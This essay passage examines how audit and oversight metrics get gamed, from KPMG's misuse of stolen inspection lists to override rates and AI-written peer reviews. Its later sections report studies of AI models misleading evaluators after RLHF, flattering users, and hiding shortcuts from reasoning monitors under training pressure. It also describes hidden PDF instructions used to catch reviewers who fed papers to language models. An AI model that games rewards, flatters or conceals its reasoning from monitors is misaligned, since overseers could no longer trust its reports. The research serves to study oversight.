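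KPMG had already issued its opinions on these clients' accounts, but this time the files were still open because auditors then had 45 days to assemble the final paperwork. Senior staff reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and proposed revisions. To hide the purpose, one of them told colleagues that the work was part of routine monitoring of 35 bank audits. The revisions could make the files look better, but investors had already received the opinions.

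The inspection results improved sharply. Inspectors had often criticised how KPMG audited banks' general allowances for bad loans, but they made no such comments in 2016. They singled out two of the seven audits as so good that the PCAOB wanted to know why. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in how KPMG had audited loan-loss allowances in six of them. These were different banks, and the inspectors may have looked harder the second time, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much the list helped. But one of the KPMG partners involved had worried that deficiencies would return the following year if the firm could not get the next list.

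KPMG did get the next list, in early 2017. A partner who received a warning about an upcoming inspection became suspicious, and the firm's management reported the matter to the regulator. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). It also began locking its files within two business days of issuing an opinion, which leaves much less time for revisions.

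The penalty also covered cheating on internal training exams. Staff shared answers, and some found that the web link to an exam contained the pass mark and that they could edit it to pass with fewer than 25% of their answers correct. The firm's training records would have shown these people as qualified.

### Visits without warning

The evidence that unannounced inspections counter this kind of preparation is weaker than one might expect. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial in 23 Danish public hospitals. Every hospital received an inspection date, but inspectors visited 12 of them about three months early, without notice. They rated nearly all of the 113 indicators on a four-point scale, and gave the top rating 95.9% of the time on unannounced visits and 96.4% on announced ones. The results rule out a difference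 as large as the five percentage points the trial had allowed for.

But the hospitals had agreed to take part only if the results stayed private and did not affect their accreditation, so managers who knew the date had no formal reason to prepare. The trial shows that notice makes little difference when nothing depends on the result, but it is much weaker evidence about inspections that can close a hospital or lose a factory its customer. In the supplier audits that Short and colleagues studied, where a bad result could matter, unannounced visits found only about 0.2 more violations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

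One explanation is that an unannounced inspection stops being a surprise once the inspectors arrive. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, comes unannounced but stays for about a week. Hospitals now often train their staff in "survey readiness", according to an AcademyHealth commentary on research into these visits. That research, *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys*, compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of those admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff took more care while inspectors were present and then returned to their usual habits, so the inspectors saw slightly better care than the hospitals normally provide.

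Auditors can also miss violations by visiting at the wrong time or going to the wrong place. Compliance Week's *The auditor’s role in supply chain due diligence* discusses a New York Times investigation into child labour that private auditors had missed. Some auditors left before children arrived for the night shift, and others never went to the sites where children worked. Auditors also reported that their own firms, and the companies that arranged and paid for the audits, pressured them to deliver light-touch findings.

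### Power's argument about auditable paperwork

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits change what organisations do all year round, not just how they tidy up before a visit. Auditors have too little time to examine all of an organisation's work, and they often lack the expertise to judge it, especially in fields such as medicine or teaching. They therefore examine the organisation's own system for controlling its work, including written procedures, records and evidence that the procedures were followed. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit. The auditor can then truthfully confirm that the system exists without finding out whether the work is good.

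Power described two ways audits can fail. In one, staff keep the records up to date for the auditor while the real work carries on separately. In the other, people change the work itself to produce good records. Power also observed that when an organisation with clean audits collapses, people usually blame the particular auditor or ask for more auditing, and seldom question how much an audit can reveal.

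The payment team's audit, which covers procedures and records rather than code, fits this description. Danish doctors made a similar complaint about hospital accreditation, saying it produced too much documentation and that preparing for visits took time away from patients.

The main reply to Power is that even imperfect audits change behaviour. Short and colleagues found 0.9 fewer violations at a factory's second audit than at its first, and 2.8 fewer at its fourth. Factories may have fixed what the first auditors found, but they could equally have learned to hide it. The lower death rate in inspection weeks is harder to fake, but it lasted only as long as the inspection. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, where researchers measured pollution independently of the audits and found that more truthful auditing reduced it.

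That evidence supports auditing in general more strongly than it supports auditing paperwork. Gujarat's auditors were supposed to measure the pollution itself, and the reform gave them reasons to do so. Random assignment and a central fund could stop an assessor from giving the payment team an overly favorable assessment, but the assessor would still be reading a list of approvals. An audit of human review would need a measurement comparable to a pollution reading, such as an independent estimate of the detection rate.

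### Who chooses the assessors of AI companies

Outside assessment of AI companies has some of the features that caused trouble in Gujarat. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that most assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers usually give assessors deeper access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. They can also substantially influence when such an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. A reader of a favourable report therefore can't easily tell whether the company had negative findings softened or withheld. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing but also know these arrangements first-hand.

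The companies see a more limited role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes outside assessment as a complement to internal safety processes, not a replacement for them. It argues that internal teams know their own systems best, while outsiders bring independent methods and specialised expertise. This is reasonable but incomplete, because knowing a system well doesn't ensure honest oversight. Some of the KPMG internal quality staff who knew the firm's audits best also ran the scheme.

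Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which assessors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues call for assessors to disclose their financial ties and for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. A waiting period might have stopped KPMG from hiring an inspector who brought that year's inspection list.

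An auditor can come to depend financially on a company that pays it no fee. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, using about $400,000 worth of AI processing that OpenAI paid for. Few non-profits could easily cover such a bill themselves, though this doesn't show that the payment influenced the findings.

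Lawmakers are starting to decide who may audit AI. By September 2026, California's legislature had passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028. OpenAI has also supported compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). But companies normally choose and pay their accounting firms, so copying that model would also copy its conflict of interest. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

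As in the Gujarat reform, AI companies could pay into a central fund that pays the assessors. Randomly assigning assessors to companies, as the reform also did, would be harder, because few organisations have the necessary expertise and each would need time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex fields like this, an auditor might stay with the same client for several years.

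How easily an audit can be re-checked depends on what the assessor examined. A second assessor can rerun a safety test if the company has kept the same version of the model. Interviews about how a company makes safety decisions are much harder to repeat, because the staff will know the questions. AI products also change so often that, according to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A re-check ten days later, which worked well for factory chimneys, might therefore test a different system from the original one.

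## Review time, comments and override rates as targets

Besides the approvals the assessor sees, the payment team's platform records when a reviewer opened a change, how long the page stayed open, what the reviewer wrote and what they rejected. These records seem to be better evidence of verification than a signature, because people who read carefully usually take time and find things to say.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest signals of this kind for monitoring people who oversee AI agents. Their warning signs include review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, reviews that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex, a falling rate of disagreement with the agent, and reviewers who don't ask for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and her colleagues would also check whether the agent's writing becomes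 more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. They draw these ideas from research on fatigue and automation and do not test them. They warn that the signals are subject to Goodhart's law and are a form of workplace surveillance.

Most of these signals compare two things, such as review time and complexity, which makes them harder to fake than a simple target level. But managers tend to turn them into simple targets.

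### Time per item

Review time is most informative when it is very short. The Cigna doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a denial cannot have read the patients' files. A long review time might mean that the reviewer read carefully, was confused or took a break.

Suppose the payment team's manager requires reviewers to spend at least ten minutes on each change. A reviewer can comply by opening a change and answering email until the time is up. This shows up in the recorded times, which used to range from one minute for a button label to an hour for refund logic but now bunch just above ten minutes, with large changes taking no longer than small ones. A reviewer who keeps several changes open at once can also log impossible totals, such as 60 ten-minute reviews in an eight-hour day.

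The manager could log scrolling and mouse movements, but people can scroll without reading. A reviewer who knows about the complexity signal can also leave large changes open for longer. Each countermeasure makes the monitoring more intrusive and the remaining gaming harder to detect.

### Comments, reasons and requests for evidence

A comment reveals more than the review time does because it identifies something the reviewer noticed. If nobody counts comments, a remark that the refund function rounds the wrong way is good evidence that the reviewer read that code. If the manager wants three comments per change, a reviewer can meet the target by suggesting a new variable name, asking for a blank line and praising a test. Comments will then cluster on formatting and in the first file, and few will lead to edits. Counting only comments that lead to edits would help somewhat, but a developer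 who wants a quick approval will rename a variable when asked.

Written reasons can show what the reviewer considered, and writing them may make people think. Mitchell and colleagues recommend prompts at high-stakes moments, such as a question about what assumption an approval rests on. A reviewer can easily satisfy such a prompt with a template like "Correct and consistent with our standards", which would fit all 1,000 of the team's changes. Software can easily find repeated wording, but a reviewer who keeps finding the same fault may have an honest reason to repeat a sentence. A better test is whether the reason would still make sense if attached to a different change.

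One advantage of counting requests for more evidence is that reviewers normally make them before deciding, while they still have something to find out. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a reviewer who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. But an experienced reviewer may need fewer answers, and an agent that supplies its test results in advance leaves less to ask about. If questions earn credit, a reviewer can ask "Did you test this?" about every risky change. An approval that arrives before the answer, or an attached log that nobody opens, is a sign that the reviewer asked only for the credit.

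### Why an override rate has no correct value

The override rate seems to measure a reviewer's independence, since someone who never disagrees with an AI system adds little. But it depends on the system as well as the reviewer. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides by mistake, then

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f.

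This assumes that reviewers override every error they find. Many combinations of the three quantities give the same rate, as these invented cases of 1,000 recommendations show:

| Case | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Correct ones overridden | Override rate | Errors left by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, attentive reviewer | 25 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 5 |
| Poor AI, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 180 |
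| Mediocre AI, reviewer rejecting at random | 100 | 2 | 18 | 2% | 98 |
| Mediocre AI, attentive reviewer | 125 | 100 | 0 | 10% | 25 |
| Good AI, overcautious reviewer | 25 | 20 | 80 | 10% | 5 |

Reviewers with an override rate of 2% can leave either 5 or 180 errors uncorrected. The approval rate has the same problem wherever reviewers can only accept or reject, because it is 100% minus the override rate.

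*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject and correct a model's outputs and also examining individual cases, because a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. British inspectors met a similar problem in *An inspection of administrative reviews*, which covers the Home Office's reviews of its own immigration decisions. They had heard that the share of overturned decisions indicated the quality of the original ones, but replied that this holds only if the reviews are of assured quality and dissatisfied applicants think well enough of the system.

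In AI research, Bodkin and colleagues treat how often staff intervene in agents' work as the closest available proxy for whether staff understand that work. But staff can intervene without understanding it, for example by asking for new versions of a failed program until one runs. The companies that Bodkin and colleagues discuss have not proposed a value at which such metrics should trigger limits on automation.

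Tracking the rate over time doesn't remove the ambiguity, because reviewers should also disagree less if the agent improves. Yu and colleagues had the same problem.

A minimum override rate can make decisions worse even when the reviewer is honest. Suppose a manager requires a 5% override rate from the attentive reviewer with the good AI system. That reviewer has found 20 of the 25 errors in 1,000 recommendations but needs 50 overrides. Even if the reviewer found all 25 errors, at least 25 overrides would have to be of correct recommendations. Token rejections made to meet the target tend to arrive shortly before the reporting deadline, fall on items where a mistake would do little harm, and leave most reviewers just above 5%. Colleagues may quietly reverse them later.

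Recording the reviewer's own decision before showing the AI's recommendation would make agreement more informative. Mitchell and colleagues favour this mainly because it stops the recommendation from anchoring the reviewer's judgement, but a manager could also use the record to see how often reviewers began with a different view and then gave way. It takes longer because the reviewer has to work out an answer instead of reacting to one. A hurried reviewer can enter a guess and then switch to the AI's answer, which would show up as a large number of disagreements in which the reviewer always gave way.

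### Monitoring data in performance reviews

Data collected to detect tired reviewers can end up in their appraisals. Mitchell and colleagues raise this as a surveillance problem, but it also makes the measurements less reliable. Reviewers have little reason to fake their review times if they know the team uses the data only to schedule breaks, but they have good reason to once short times cost them a bonus.

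They recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and rewarding high-quality oversight. Removing targets is easier, because rewarding quality requires a way to measure it, and none of the measures so far can distinguish an attentive reviewer of a good AI from an inattentive reviewer of a poor one. A cautious manager could respond to an unusual pattern by looking at a few of the reviews, without drawing a conclusion about the reviewer from the pattern alone.

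### Reasons required only for disagreement

Even without a target, a form can lower the override rate by making it less work to agree than to disagree. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) is a disputed example. It applies rules to immigration records and recommends which cases and actions officials should consider next. An official then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

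The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which settles disputes over freedom-of-information requests, that "there are no targets on levels of accept and rejects" and that staff are encouraged to reject unsuitable recommendations (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). The department also said that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant. An accepted recommendation is carried out only when staff enter the action in the main casework system.

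Privacy International, a campaign group, analysed documents disclosed by the Home Office and reports that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. It argues that this pushes them towards accepting. It also says the training materials refer to recommendations about deportations and the conditions of immigration bail. The Home Office denies that IPIC recommends whether to grant applications or bail, and says it only prioritises cases for officials to work on. The ICO accepted this account when deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the documents, but it did not test how carefully officials reviewed the recommendations.

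How far the extra work shifts decisions depends on how much officials care about the outcome. Suppose an official thinks a recommendation is wrong with probability p, that a wrong decision either way costs V, and that writing a reason costs k. Accepting has an expected cost of pV, and rejecting costs (1 − p)V + k. The official therefore rejects only if

p > ½ + k/(2V).

If giving reasons for a rejection takes no effort, the official rejects whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If writing them feels 40% as bad as making a wrong decision, the official rejects only when at least 70% sure the recommendation is wrong. Requiring reasons for both answers cancels the effect, because the effort is then the same either way. Officials would also have to record why they agreed, instead of just clicking to accept.

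Requiring reasons only for rejections also has a sensible purpose. Those reasons show the people who maintain the rules where the rules go wrong, and officials forced to justify thousands of routine acceptances would probably use template answers. An organisation could instead ask for reasons on a random sample of acceptances and rejections, which keeps the extra work small and gives officials no incentive to prefer either.

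Computer Weekly reports that the group filed a 94-page complaint about IPIC and a second tool in August 2025, alleging that "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. More than a year later, Chiusi (2026) still described IPIC as opaque in *Automated Discrimination*. A published acceptance rate would not settle whether the nudges work, for the reasons in the table above. The Home Office could test this by requiring officials in some randomly chosen offices to give reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation, then comparing their decisions with those in other offices.

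### AI-written reviews at machine-learning conferences

Inventing a specific comment about a piece of work used to take almost as much effort as reading the work. An AI model can now write three comments and a reason for each of the payment team's 1,000 changes, all different and referring to particular lines. The usual traces of gaming, such as repeated wording and remarks confined to the first file, then disappear. Written explanations also lose the advantage they had in the multitask model, where explaining a change helped the reviewer check it, because a reviewer can paste in an explanation without working anything out.

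The best evidence of how often this happens comes from academic peer review. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. One banned all use of large language models (LLMs), and the other allowed limited use of them to help understand papers and polish reviews. Every reviewer under the ban had chosen it or said they were fine with either policy.

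Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers enforced the ban by hiding an instruction in each paper's PDF for any LLM reading it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000, so reviewers were extremely unlikely to use both by accident. The phrases turned up in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use an LLM, and a person checked each case. The organisers deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

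Those 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference. That total includes reviews by people who were allowed some LLM help, so the share was higher among reviewers under the ban. The method also missed many violations by design. It caught reviewers who gave an LLM the PDF and copied the result, and news of it was public for almost the whole review period. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests, but a reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the LLM's text.

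A later anonymous survey suggests how much the organisers missed. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports that 22.5% of responding reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one use that the rules explicitly prohibited. The survey had 1,486 respondents, at a conference with over 17,000 reviewers, and they may not be typical. It also counted any forbidden use, so it doesn't follow that an LLM wrote 22.5% of the reviews.

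The conference randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either a ban on LLM use or a more permissive policy. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7% longer, but the policy had almost no effect on scores, final decisions or reviewers' confidence. Measuring thoroughness by length would have favored the permissive policy, although nothing else in the results suggests more scrutiny. The experiment compares the policies rather than the effects of LLM use itself, because many people under the ban used LLMs anyway.

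### How far detectors disagree

Most organisations can't hide instructions in everything they send for review, so they would have to judge from the text. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites an estimate that AI-generated reviews rose from nearly zero before 2022 to about 20% in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and to about 12% at the journal *Nature Communications*. Such estimates depend heavily on the detector. For *Sem-Detect* (2026), researchers ran two detectors on reviews of roughly 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026:

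| Detector's verdict | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Human draft refined by AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

The true shares are unknown. The two detectors' estimates of the share of fully AI-generated reviews differ by a factor of almost five, but both detectors classified more than half of all reviews as at least partly AI-generated.

Detectors do most harm when they mistake polished reviews for generated ones. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that a commercial detector, Pangram, wrongly flagged about 3% of reviews that people had written and AI had polished. If 61% of reviews are polished and 5% are generated, as Sem-Detect estimates, more than a quarter of the reviews flagged by a detector with this error rate would be human-written, even if it caught every generated review.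 *Gen-Review* (2025) found that another detector wrongly flagged six ICLR reviews from 2019 to 2022, before LLMs were publicly available.

Detecting LLM-written reviews wouldn't reveal whether a reviewer had read the paper. The ICML organisers stressed that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. One reviewer may study a paper for a day and let an LLM write up the conclusions, while another may type a few vague sentences after reading only the abstract. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose LLM use and makes them responsible for whatever the LLM writes. This gives organisers someone to hold to account, but the disclosure is itself a sign-off that reviewers can give without checking the text.

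### Good reviews without a reader

AI-written reviews can also be good, which makes them harder to dismiss as fakes. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with well-paid experts' reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct.

Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, disputes how much this comparison shows. King and Worthington used ChatGPT to judge some of the reviews, a method other researchers have criticised because AI models tend to produce similar judgements. King and Worthington also asked former editors which reviews they preferred, but Li argues that editors who haven't studied a paper closely can't judge a review's scientific depth. In another study that Li cites, authors rated human reviews higher on everything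 except clarity and politeness. At a large AI conference, authors preferred the AI review in more categories but complained of nitpicking, wordiness and weak judgement of the big picture. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors.

Li's objection to the editors adds to the problem for oversight metrics, because a manager who checks whether reviewers are doing their job is usually in the same position as the editors, reading the review without having studied the work. If AI reviews impress experienced editors, they will probably impress the manager too, whether or not they are scientifically deep. A company that only wants to find errors might still benefit from AI reviews, but it can't count them as evidence that a person checked anything.

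### The argument that peer review will collapse

AI also increases the amount of work that needs checking. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model what happens when this outgrows reviewers' capacity. They define verification pressure as

Λ = R × C / B,

where R is the number of claims arriving in a given period, C is the cost of checking one properly, and B is the capacity for checking. Reviewers can verify every claim while Λ is at most 1. Beyond that they verify a share q = 1/Λ and judge the rest by appearances, such as polished writing or a small gain on a benchmark. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

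ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r),

where r compares the variance of the errors in judging by appearances with the variance in true quality. If claims need four times the available capacity and r is 1, reviewers verify a quarter of them and the correlation is 0.80.

This formula slightly overestimates the correlation. It assumes every paper is judged on a blend of one quarter verification and three quarters appearance, but in the scenario it is meant to model, reviewers verify some papers and not others. In that case (1 − q) replaces (1 − q)², and the correlation falls to 0.76.

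The collapse comes from the authors of papers, who divide their effort between sound work and looking good. An author who puts a share e into sound work gets

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e),

where f is the return on sound work and γ the return on looking good when nobody verifies. Effort on sound work falls to zero once (1 − q)γ reaches f′(0), the return on the first bit of sound work. Take f(e) = 2e − e² as an invented example, with reviewers still verifying a quarter of claims. If γ is 1, authors put 62.5% of their effort into sound work. If AI writing tools raise γ to 3, they put in none. Scores can still look reliable at that point, so a venue's good reputation is no guarantee against collapse.

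You et al. call the collapse inevitable if checking capacity stays fixed while the volume of claims and the ease of imitation grow exponentially. That follows from their assumptions, but a shortage of checking alone is not enough to cause it. With γ at 1, authors in the example would still put half their effort into sound work if nobody verified anything. The model also leaves out some motives, such as fear of a public retraction years later. The model does fit a reviewer who divides time between checking code and writing comments, since AI makes comments much easier to produce but leaves human checking about as slow as before.

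They recommend using AI to expand checking capacity, for example by testing whether a paper's code matches its claims, instead of training it to imitate human reviews. Automated checks of written answers are not enough. They cite a 2024 experiment at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, in which an LLM assistant helped authors comply with a checklist but accepted fabricated justifications.

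A failing test is harder to fake because someone else can run it. If a reviewer on the payment team attaches a test showing that the refund function rounds the wrong way, a colleague can run it in seconds and confirm the error, whether a person or an AI wrote the test. But a careful reviewer of a sound change has no failing test to attach.

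## AI systems trained on human approval

Like the people and organisations in the cases so far, an AI system can adapt to a metric, because developers use human approval both to train AI systems and to judge how good they are. Suppose the company that supplies the payment team's coding agent trains the next version on its customers' decisions to approve or reject changes. The team's 1,000 approvals then help shape how the agent writes code and how it describes that code to reviewers.

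### How an approval becomes a reward

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a system's outputs. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, since paying people to rate every output during training would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the system to make outputs with high predicted ratings more likely.

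*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the reward that the reward model predicts. Training directly raises the predicted reward, but it raises correctness only to the extent that the reward model tracks it.

Approval can also influence a system without RLHF. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers often evaluate deployed agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. A developer who tests several versions and releases the one with the fewest rejections has selected for approval, even if the training data included no approvals.

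If an AI system's summaries vary in style and people approve the confident ones more often, training on that approval will make confident summaries more common, whether or not the work behind them has improved. This can happen without any intent on the system's part. It resembles the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, except that the developer's own training pushes the system towards the metric.

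An invented example shows how much depends on the reviewer's state. The agent submits changes that are correct or faulty, with a plain or a polished summary, and the reviewer approves these shares of them:

| Change | Alert reviewer approves | Tired reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain summary | 90% | 80% |
| Correct, polished summary | 95% | 98% |
| Faulty, plain summary | 25% | 70% |
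| Faulty, polished summary | 40% | 90% |

With the alert reviewer, correct code raises the chance of approval by 55 to 65 percentage points, and a polished summary raises it by 5 to 15. With the tired reviewer, correct code adds only 8 to 10 points and a polished summary adds 18 to 20. The tired reviewer is therefore more likely to approve a faulty change with a polished summary than a correct change with a plain one, so training on this reviewer's approvals would mostly reward polish.

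### The loop from tired reviewers to worse signals

Mitchell and colleagues argue that this process could reinforce itself. Overseeing an agent for long periods tires people, and they start approving plans because the rationale reads fluently. If the developer treats those approvals as successes, training favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These outputs give reviewers even less reason to think, so their next approvals are weaker evidence that the work was good.

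Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop. They have partial evidence for it but have not observed a full cycle. Some evidence supports the first step, such as the fall in blocked commands over long sessions in Anthropic's permission-prompt study. For the effect of agreeable outputs, they cite research in which users preferred and trusted chatbots that validated them more often than other people would. They also cite a study of real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs or actions drifted away from reality, yet the users rated those conversations favourably. Both studies concern people chatting with an AI system, which is different from reviewing its code.

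The middle step, training on these approvals, is harder to check because outsiders usually can't see which approvals a developer uses. It may also matter less than it used to. Developers can train coding agents on automated tests without a reviewer, and Mitchell and colleagues describe an economic shift towards feedback from AI models. They see this shift as another reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting these systems, but it also means that fewer of a tired reviewer's mistakes reach the next version.

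Researchers could directly test whether hurried approvals make an agent's summaries more confident. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common in a model. A developer that recorded how long each approval took could use a similar method to run this test.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

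The best-known experiment on approval as a training signal is now mainly of historical interest. Wen and colleagues compared each of two small language models before and after RLHF. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. They tried two reward models for the question-answering model, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

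They then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. The evaluators did not know which version of a model they were judging, and they earned more for correct judgements. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models hardly became more accurate. The evaluators also got worse at their job:

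| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions and problems that both versions got wrong, so a change in accuracy can't explain its figures. Each question offered two possible answers, so evaluators with an error rate of 58.5% did worse than chance. Less effort doesn't explain the figures either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers, sometimes with invented evidence, and wrote code that was harder to read.

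Wen and colleagues had no large set of human judgements of the programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. They defended this by showing that the reward agreed with their evaluators' judgements almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63). But a reward based on only two easy tests encourages bad programs, whether or not people approve of them.

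Later work found more serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they reran one of the three settings with the problems corrected, they found no evidence for the original claim. They did not rerun the other two settings, but the percentages in the table can no longer serve as estimates of what ordinary RLHF does.

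Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model provides some evidence of a milder form of this. The updated model, released in April 2025, flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed.

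### A penalty on written reasoning

Human approval is one of several records that developers can turn into a reward. Another is the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. Developers read this text, usually with the help of another AI model, to check for shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Developers may be tempted to penalise any reasoning that mentions a shortcut.

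*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning too. The run did not contribute to any production model. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61% over the course of training, but features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

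If the 26% reflects a real increase in shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. A manager who tracked only mentions would have reported that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

Google also ran a comparable test in which the process that gave the reward could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of the shortcut stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. This is one comparison between small runs, and it relies on Google being able to recognise a shortcut that the model did not mention. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

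*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an experiment in which one model monitored another's reasoning during coding tasks. This revealed much more than monitoring its actions alone. Researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the monitored model's reward. A little of this training improved behaviour, but with too much, the model still cheated at a significant rate and its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

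The two studies differ on whether the penalty helped. OpenAI's result suggests that light pressure can help before the record stops being informative, while Google reports more signs of shortcuts at the end of its run than at the start. The difference may come from the models, the tasks or the strength of the penalty. In both studies, however, the text improved far more than the behaviour.

### Watching a record and training on it

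If developers penalise a model for the shortcuts it mentions, it can avoid the penalty by no longer taking them or by no longer mentioning them. The second is often the smaller change because the model keeps whatever it gained from the shortcut. Before the penalty, nothing in training rewarded the model for writing something different from what it did, so the text was a reasonable guide to its behaviour. Text that is good evidence while developers only monitor it can therefore become poor evidence once they train on it.

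*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) distinguishes between how well a monitor works on an ordinary model and how well it keeps working under optimisation. It cites research that supports this distinction, including an experiment that held accuracy constant and found that training against a monitor made models harder to monitor. A developer who has tested a monitor only on ordinary models can't assume it will keep working under optimisation.

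A record can become less informative even when developers keep it out of the reward. The same paper cites work in which researchers rewarded or penalised only a model's final output, yet its reasoning also became less revealing, and this carried over to other tasks. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour in the models that the UK AI Security Institute tests before release. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Because this trend is across models with different training, it doesn't establish that training on the records caused the decline.

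Monitoring is also rarely passive. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model without penalising the reasoning in any of them, then releases the one whose reasoning looks cleanest, the developer has still selected for clean-looking reasoning. That version may just mention fewer of its shortcuts, not take fewer. Choosing among 20 versions applies far less pressure than thousands of training steps, but the pressure grows each time the developer changes the training in response to a monitor's reports and then checks the result with the same monitor.

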